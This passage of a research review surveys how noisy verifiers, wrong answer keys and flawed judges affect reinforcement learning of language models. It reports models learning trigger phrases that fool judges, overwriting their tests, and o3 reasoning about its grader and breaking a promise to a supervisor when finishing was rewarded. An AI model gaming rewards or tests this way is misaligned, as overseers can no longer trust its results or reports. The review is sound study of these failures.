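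Heavier noise clearly lowered scores. The best score in each run averaged 0.900 without noise, 0.817 at 40% noise and 0.599 at 50%. The test results carried no information at 50% noise, yet the score was still above the untrained model's 0.487. Plesner and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for answers without a proper code block, which the noise did not affect, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

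### Why flipping a whole group does less harm

Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of placing errors at the same 10% rate. The scores below are each run's best, averaged where there was more than one run.

| What the noise flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every test for every answer in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
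| Every test for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the group lowered scores by about a point, while errors in separate answers lowered them by three to five. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same in both models.

Part of the reason is that the reversed updates cancel only some of the correct ones. Flipping the whole group reverses every advantage but keeps its size, as with the shared mistake described earlier. If this happens 10% of the time, nine updates in ten push the right way and one pushes the wrong way, which leaves 80% of the clean push on average. In general, flipping the group with probability f leaves a fraction 1 − 2f of the clean push. Over the first 260 steps, the model trained on each problem about 33 times, and the experimenters drew new noise each time, so the reversals had many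 chances to average out.

This alone does not explain the advantage over single flips, since flipping each answer separately with a 10% chance still leaves about 82% of the push in a group of two right and two wrong answers. A more likely explanation involves groups in which all the answers are equally good. Suppose the model gets all sixteen right. A whole-group flip leaves their rewards equal, so the model does not change. Single flips change at least one of the sixteen rewards 81% of the time, and the update then penalises a right answer. These penalties are random and cancel out in the long run, but each one disturbs the model, and they become more frequent as it masters the problems. Plesner and colleagues say only that single flips can reorder the answers within a group, and they do not treat the algebra as proof of the cause.

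They found similar tolerance in one check outside programming, on graduate-level science questions. Trained models scored 0.600 without noise, 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.603 with 30%, with one run at each level.

### When a delay becomes a loss

The claim that noise only slows learning is true in the equation because the model can train for as long as it needs, nothing else constrains it, and the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Real training usually fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

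In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML workshop, 2026), Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested whether extra computing makes up for a noisy verifier. They trained two small Qwen models on school arithmetic problems, set the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers between 0% and 50%, and varied the number of answers per question from 8 to 32. More answers raised accuracy at every noise level but did not eliminate the gap between noisy and error-free verification. According to the curve they fitted to the larger model's results, setting both error rates to 40% lowers accuracy by about 18 points, and doubling the number of answers recovers 3.4 points.

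In another test with equal error rates, the larger model did better with 64 answers and a verifier that was wrong 30% of the time than with 4 answers and a perfect verifier. More computation can therefore make up for verifier errors, but here it took sixteen times as many answers.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data because the training reward had levelled off, but slow progress towards perfect accuracy looks much the same. In Rad and colleagues' equation, when a verifier has false negatives, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t late in training, so halving it requires doubling the total number of training steps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' study therefore establishes a gap at realistic budgets, but not whether the gap would persist with unlimited training.

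It also used a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting policy, and with this penalty the theory itself predicts a permanent gap. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A noisy verifier weakens the effect of the reward, so the balance lies closer to the starting policy. If half the answers are wrong at the outset and the reward term has ten times the penalty's weight, their equation predicts that the error rate settles at about 7% with a perfect verifier and about 14% with the verifier that has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. When J is negative, the penalty helps by preventing total collapse.

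Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the reverse of the result on Python problems. The equation's symmetry may explain the difference. With a perfect verifier, their fitted curves put the larger model's accuracy at 61% to 68%, where false negatives should do more harm. They put the smaller model's at 40% to 53%, where false positives should do at least as much harm as false negatives. The smaller model's curve matches this prediction, with 30% false positives alone lowering accuracy by about 6 points and 30% false negatives alone by about 2.

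The larger model's curve shows hardly any difference between the two kinds of error. Accuracy on that curve even peaks at 30% false positives, several points above the result with a perfect verifier. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that false positives can act as a helpful disturbance, but they urge caution about this peak. With one run per setting, it may only reflect the shape of the fitted curve. Plesner and colleagues also tested unequal error rates, but their test cannot settle the matter because, with their method, swapping the two rates produces the same distribution of advantages.

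### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key is the most ordinary violation of the third condition, that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the false negative rate is 1 and J equals minus the false positive rate. If the model never gives the key's answer, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If 30% of its wrong answers match the key, J is −0.3, and training on that question moves the model towards the key's mistake. This can happen even when the average J over the dataset is well above zero.

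Zhu and Kang studied the harmful version. They began with a set of wrong answer keys that Shao and colleagues had built in 2025 from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Eight of the 20 keys they sampled were actually right, either because the question had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. After a larger check with GPT-5 models and by hand, they discarded 16.4% of the set and kept 12,769 questions with wrong keys.

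Zhu and Kang then trained the same model on these wrong keys. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on right keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. Accuracy was no better than after training that rewarded any answer in the required box, right or wrong. The average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones, because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. When allowed several attempts per question, the model solved fewer questions than before training.

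Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and the loss grew with the share of wrong keys. Algorithms designed to tolerate noise, including one that corrects for known error rates, did not recover the loss at 50%.

The same was true of human mistakes. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is the strongest evidence that noise does more than slow learning, because nobody introduced the errors deliberately. It also indicates how much error learning can tolerate, since 62% of the examples were faulty.

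Some models tolerate far more wrong answer keys than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some answer keys with each model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, most models finished close to the results they reached with correct keys. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong keys. However, Meta's Llama models got worse in those subjects when 50% or more of the keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

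During training, Llama's reward in mathematics rose almost identically whether the answer keys were right or wrong, so the model was fitting whatever answers it received. A language-model judge also found that Llama's reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when the answer was right. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models like Llama memorise answers, whereas models with relevant pretraining learn reasoning that carries over to new questions.

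This result and Zhu and Kang's seem to conflict partly because they rest on different comparisons. A model trained with faulty answer keys can improve a great deal over its starting point and still perform much worse than it would have with correct ones.

### Rewards with no information in them

Shao and colleagues reported a more puzzling result in their 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*. Qwen2.5-Math improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. A random reward has a J of zero, so the equation predicts no systematic change. Training on wrong answer keys raised the model's accuracy by up to 24 points, within 5 points of the gain from right keys. Promptfoo, a company that sells testing tools, notes in its blog post *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Makes Models Faster, Not Smarter* that the gains did not reliably appear in two other families of open models, Llama 3 and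 OLMo 2.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that training brings out reasoning habits the model acquired in pretraining. A random reward may be able to do this because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the probability of each token. Rad and colleagues leave clipping out of their derivation because its effect is tiny compared with that of an informative reward. At J = 0 the reward is uninformative, so only small effects like this one remain. They might strengthen habits that are already common, which would help a model whose common habits are good. In Rad and colleagues' runs at J = 0, though, the gain on Python problems was only 0.6 points.

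Others suspect that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. If so, almost any training might prompt the model to recall answers it had memorised. Promptfoo provides secondhand evidence for this, reporting later research in which only accurate rewards, not random ones, helped on datasets free of such leaks.

Zhu and Kang attribute the gain from "wrong" keys to flawed data. At least 16% of those keys were right, so the model had received useful rewards. Once they removed the right keys, the remaining gain was about what a model gets from learning to put its answer in a box. This accounts for much of the result with wrong keys, but it cannot explain gains from random rewards, which don't depend on the key.

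Zhu and Kang also trained on random keys, whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This test differs from Shao and colleagues' random rewards because a random key rewards only an occasional lucky match. When one answer in a group of sixteen matches by luck, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, which may be why the model got worse instead of just failing to learn.

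Researchers have most directly tested one part of the pretraining explanation, the claim that a model's earlier training determines what it can gain from poor rewards. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The model then improved when 70% of the answer keys were wrong, whereas the standard version had made no progress. Worked solutions alone were not enough, and the extra text followed by solutions without the reasoning brought only modest gains.

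## Mistakes the agent can learn to trigger

When an agent learns to trigger a verifier's false positives, the verifier's error rate rises during training, so even a verifier that starts with a Youden's index close to 1 can ruin the agent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known errors to an otherwise perfect verifier.

### Four outcomes on one arithmetic task

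The task was to add and subtract between three and six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the exact answer, so the experimenters could track the true reward even while the model received a faulty one. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions, and the model answered each one four times. At the start, both models got about a fifth of the questions right.

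Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In an ideal run, the verifier makes practically no mistakes. In a delayed run, accuracy lags behind that of the ideal run but ends near it. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stalls well below that of the ideal run. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 fresh questions after training.

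| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula markup | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
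| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

One of the results labelled "delayed" may be a lasting loss. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers at random, the model finished 13.5 points below the ideal run, and the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap. Some of the improvement before the plateaus may also be superficial, since untrained Qwen scores 20.6% with ordinary sampling but 53.3% when it favours its likelier words more strongly. The overall pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

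### Why "Certainly" stalls training and "python" ruins it

Both words earned the same reward but led to different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with it and then solved the problem, mostly correctly. Once every answer contained the word, every answer earned a reward of 1, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. The models kept the skill they had gained by then.

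Models rewarded for inserting the word "python" also wrote something like a Python program and made up its output. Training reinforced this whole habit, which replaced the arithmetic. For the sum above, one answer ended in −33.054, when the right result is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is

C(t) = average of A* over all answers that contain t

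where A* is the advantage an answer would have received from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse.

Suppose a model gives four answers to each of two questions. The last two columns show the advantages when the verifier also accepts any answer containing the word.

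| Answer | Word it contains | Perfect verifier | "Certainly" accepted | "python" accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, right | Certainly | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1b, right | neither | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1c, wrong | Certainly | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1d, wrong | python | −1.00 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 2a, right | Certainly | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 2b, wrong | python | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
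| 2c, wrong | neither | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| 2d, wrong | neither | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

The conditional advantage of "Certainly" is (1.00 − 1.00 + 1.73) / 3, or +0.58. For "python" it is (−1.00 − 0.58) / 2, or −0.79. When the verifier accepts "Certainly", the average advantage of the answers containing it rises from +0.58 to +0.96, so the flaw strengthens an update that was already in a useful direction. When the verifier accepts "python", the average goes from −0.79 to +0.79, so training reinforces the use of "python" when it would have reduced it with a perfect verifier.

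How common the trigger is before training also matters. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 more times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
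| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with positive values both led to plateaus, because even a rare phrase spreads if right answers tend to contain it. The other two had almost the same negative value but opposite results. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was half as common, and the model rewarded for it stopped using it while learning to do the sums. With only one run per phrase, the comparison is better evidence for the general trend than for any exact threshold.

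A trigger also has to work reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% neither model learned to use it. The verifier always rewards a correct answer, so once the model gets most sums right, doing the arithmetic yields more reward on average than a trigger that works half the time.

### Near misses and false negatives

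A verifier that accepts near misses soon rewards almost every answer. In these runs, the false positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50, and training stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by accepting only those above the right number, or only those below it. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo.

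The reason is probably that a one-sided range rewards a biased aim. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's results scatter by up to 5 either way. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 is always rewarded. If it accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 fails about half the time, while aiming at 105 is always rewarded. Training with the one-sided range therefore teaches the model to aim too high, while the two-sided range only fails to teach it to be exact.

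Accepting near misses can also cause collapse rather than a plateau. Egashira and colleagues saw this at every tolerance except the smallest, one part in ten thousand, when they started from a Qwen model that already followed instructions well. They suggest that this model could already get close to the right number, so the reward gave it no incentive to improve.

False negatives do less harm because they never reward a wrong answer. The model can still earn rewards by giving correct answers in a form the verifier accepts. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and learned the arithmetic. OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and its accuracy recovered too. A model can recover this way only if the verifier accepts some correct answers, so it learns nothing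 about a subject in which the verifier rejects every answer.

### Judges that accept empty answers

The planted words imitate the stock openings that fool real judges. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and ended up containing little but a stock opening. Gupta and Joshi report that one such phrase came to make up 94.26% of the outputs. When Zhao and colleagues tested the phrase on questions from many subjects, the judge accepted it 67.0% of the time.

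Some types of judge resist this better than others. *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the study of answer checkers cited earlier, compared generative verifiers, which write out a judgement, with discriminative ones, which only assign a label. According to Gupta and Joshi, simple meaningless patterns fooled the generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, but the discriminative ones resisted them. During training, a model learned to exploit a generative verifier fine-tuned for the job, and its measured reward diverged from its true reward near step 450. This did not happen with a discriminative verifier.

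One repair is to train the judge on the kind of empty answers it wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by another model, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as incorrect. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges on the mixture. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, including phrases not in the training data. They also agreed with human graders about as well as before, so they had not simply become stricter. However, the test used fixed answers, and no model was trained with the new judges supplying its reward.

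Li and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested a repaired judge during training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs within about 170 steps. The researchers searched for short strings that fooled the judge and retrained it on them. The retraining cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. Across two datasets, it prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused.

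A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining therefore fixes the weaknesses that a search has found, but the model may still find others. The evidence also comes from a single pairing of model and judge.

### Which flaw the agent finds first

*From Accuracy to Robustness* left a puzzle. The fine-tuned verifier that the model exploited was more accurate than the general model it was built from. The general model also failed many tests with meaningless answers, yet no agent exploited it in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

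exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step of 256 answers. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The agent should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

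Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics against seven judges and checked for 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer. By itself, the model produced only 19 such answers in 174,760, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that included them. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

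In a retest of the two judges from the puzzle, the fine-tuned verifier accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the general model. On hard questions, agents exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the general model in one. Yet the fine-tuned verifier judged ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%), so accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to which judge agents will exploit during training.

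All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard questions. On these questions, the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training, so a successful trick received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions they accepted nearly two thirds, and the same trick received 0.7 to 0.8. Exposure predicts only which pattern takes hold first. In several runs, another pattern later replaced it because the judge accepted the new one more often.

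These results depend on the artificial fine-tuning. Without it, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps, even against a weak judge. Larger models might also find tricks other than the 14 kinds the researchers watched for.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A wrong program that passes a weak test suite once will pass it every time, so these errors are systematic too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured their effect in an experiment whose main hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. Two sets of five 400-step runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One set used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

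With the original tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, and the training reward was 8.37 points higher than with the larger suite. But on 292 tasks kept out of training, the models trained on the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74).

The experiment could not have shown a large loss, because both sets of models gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out tasks from the same collection. Zhang's upper limit on the gap, 0.75 points, is still between a quarter and a third of that gain. The leak was also smaller than it looked, since Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and found that only 47.6% were really wrong programs. Most of the others came from faults in the larger suite or inputs that the task did not allow.

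Even so, nothing suggests that the model was learning to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up about the same share of rewards at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes. On the task with the most wrong programs, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and that training did not teach it new ones. Two other model families gave similar results during training, although only one family's 800-step runs could have detected modest growth in the false-positive share.

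The most likely reason for the difference from the judge experiments is how many problems one trick works on. The word "python" earns a reward on every sum, and a stock phrase can fool a judge on most questions, so each lucky reward strengthens a habit that also earns rewards on other problems. But a wrong program that passes one task's tests is useless for the next task.

Zhang's data fit this explanation. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. Training therefore reinforced errors, but these differed from task to task, and the agent never learned a single habit from them.

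A widely useful trick must also be easy to perform. In one of Egashira and colleagues' side experiments, the verifier accepted any answer of a certain length. This trick worked on every question, but most lengths were hard for the models to hit, and training was usually only delayed. No study has varied how many questions a trick works on while holding its frequency and difficulty constant, so the explanation rests on comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

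If a model can change the tests as well as the program, it can cheat on every task in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite their tests, and two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In another set of runs, six models first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six started cheating within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed.

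### Models that work out what the grader rewards

The most general trick an agent could learn is to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. Their study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In an example from the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

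A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

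grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

The documents had to describe the opposing preference as well as the grader's, because a model that wanted to please users might otherwise have assumed that they liked the same style. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model might disbelieve them in a prompt, or recognise that it was being tested.

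The gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions of o3, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two. The gap between the two sides changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law.

Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task.

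| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader wanted the task finished. Reading that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word. Its honesty depended largely on what it believed would earn a reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

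Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit their tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so rewarding one specific exploit seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

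The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways. The study also measured how models respond to a grader's known preferences, not whether they discover its mistakes. If reward-seeking helps models discover mistakes, a trigger's rarity offers less protection than the arithmetic experiments suggest. OLMo stopped using "let me verify" because it seldom produced the phrase by chance, but a model that reasons about its grader could try such a phrase on purpose.

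## How optimising a learned reward model comes to lower true performance

The judges in the last section failed on inputs that were easy to identify, such as a stock phrase. A reward model trained on human preferences gives every answer a graded score, and its mistakes are harder to identify. When an agent trains against such a model, the score often keeps rising while the true reward rises for a time and then falls. Training past the point where the true reward peaks is called over-optimisation.

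A reward model fitted to a limited sample of judgements will overrate some outputs. Its average error can still be low if those outputs are rare among ordinary answers. Searching for high-scoring answers will therefore find both good answers and overrated ones.

### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

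Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scorer A adds an independent random error with the same distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real in this case:

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any score is then error. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55, of which 1.77 is quality and the rest is error. The error averages zero over all answers, but picking the highest score favours answers whose error is positive.

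Scorer B is exact for 999 answers in 1,000. It gives a score of 10 to the remaining one, a poor answer with a true quality of −1.

| Answers to choose from | Scorer A: winning score | Scorer A: true quality | Scorer B: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.73 | −1.00 |

With scorer A, half of the selection effort is wasted, but selecting from more answers always helps. Scorer B has a mean absolute error of 0.011, against 0.8 for A, so it would do better on any ordinary accuracy test. It also picks better answers than A from samples of up to 100. But a sample of 1,000 contains an overrated answer 63% of the time, and B always picks that answer when it is present.

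### The gold-model experiments

To find the turning point for a real reward model, researchers need the true reward of a great many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold reward changed.

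They measured how far optimisation had moved a policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. To calculate it, one takes answers from the new policy and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
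reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, α sets the early rise, and β sets the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 10. These values only illustrate the shape, since best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

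Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before true performance fell. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the learned reward nor the true one. A KL distance that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

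Independent normal error, as in scorer A, cannot make true performance peak and then decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, similarly attribute the decline to the reward model staying fixed while the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

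The gold-model method can measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between the large one and what people want.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning curve describes it there too. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

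Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no information about the rest. At most, the agent can choose the best relevant answer among the compared answers, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

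With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 3.9, and allowing a KL divergence above 7.6 does not raise that limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by about 4%. A designer should therefore let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a larger budget adds no guaranteed gain and allows over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy or use human labels.

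A third change concerns how to choose a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language-model judges to compare short stories. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But policies trained by the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

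A judge that agrees more often with the gold model can still be a worse supervisor. Training raised one 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83% of story pairs. Raychev and colleagues measured the policies in Elo points, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons. The policy that learned from the trained judge rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. At that step, the policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. In a separate test, a version of the judge saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, was a better supervisor than a later version with 82.3%.

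These results should not count against reasoning judges in general, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The verdict-only supervisors' advantage also depends on the gold model, which was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family. A different and larger judge preferred the policies from verdict-only supervisors in only 42 of 80 comparisons. One of those policies opened 94% of its stories with the same line at the point where the gold model rated it highest, so the policies may have been exploiting the gold model too.

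Raychev and colleagues also complicate an earlier finding about agent size. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. However, the first study measures progress in KL divergence and the second in training steps, so larger policies may simply reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

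### A good fit to the data and a bad policy

A learned reward can be unsafe to maximise even when the reward model was trained on a lot of data and has a low error. Developers measure that error as an average over some collection of behaviour, so errors on rare behaviour add little to it. But an agent that maximises the learned reward can make rare behaviour common.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one kind of behaviour makes up 1% of the data. If the reward model scores this behaviour 1 when its true reward is 0, and makes no other mistake, its average error on the data is 0.01. An agent that learns to behave only in this way has a true reward of 0. If it could have earned 1, its regret is 1, a hundred times the average error.

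More data on the rare behaviour would correct that mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even the reward that best fits people's judgements can still produce a bad policy. This happens because people often prefer a situation for what it leads to, so their preferences reflect its long-term value, whereas the agent needs its immediate reward.

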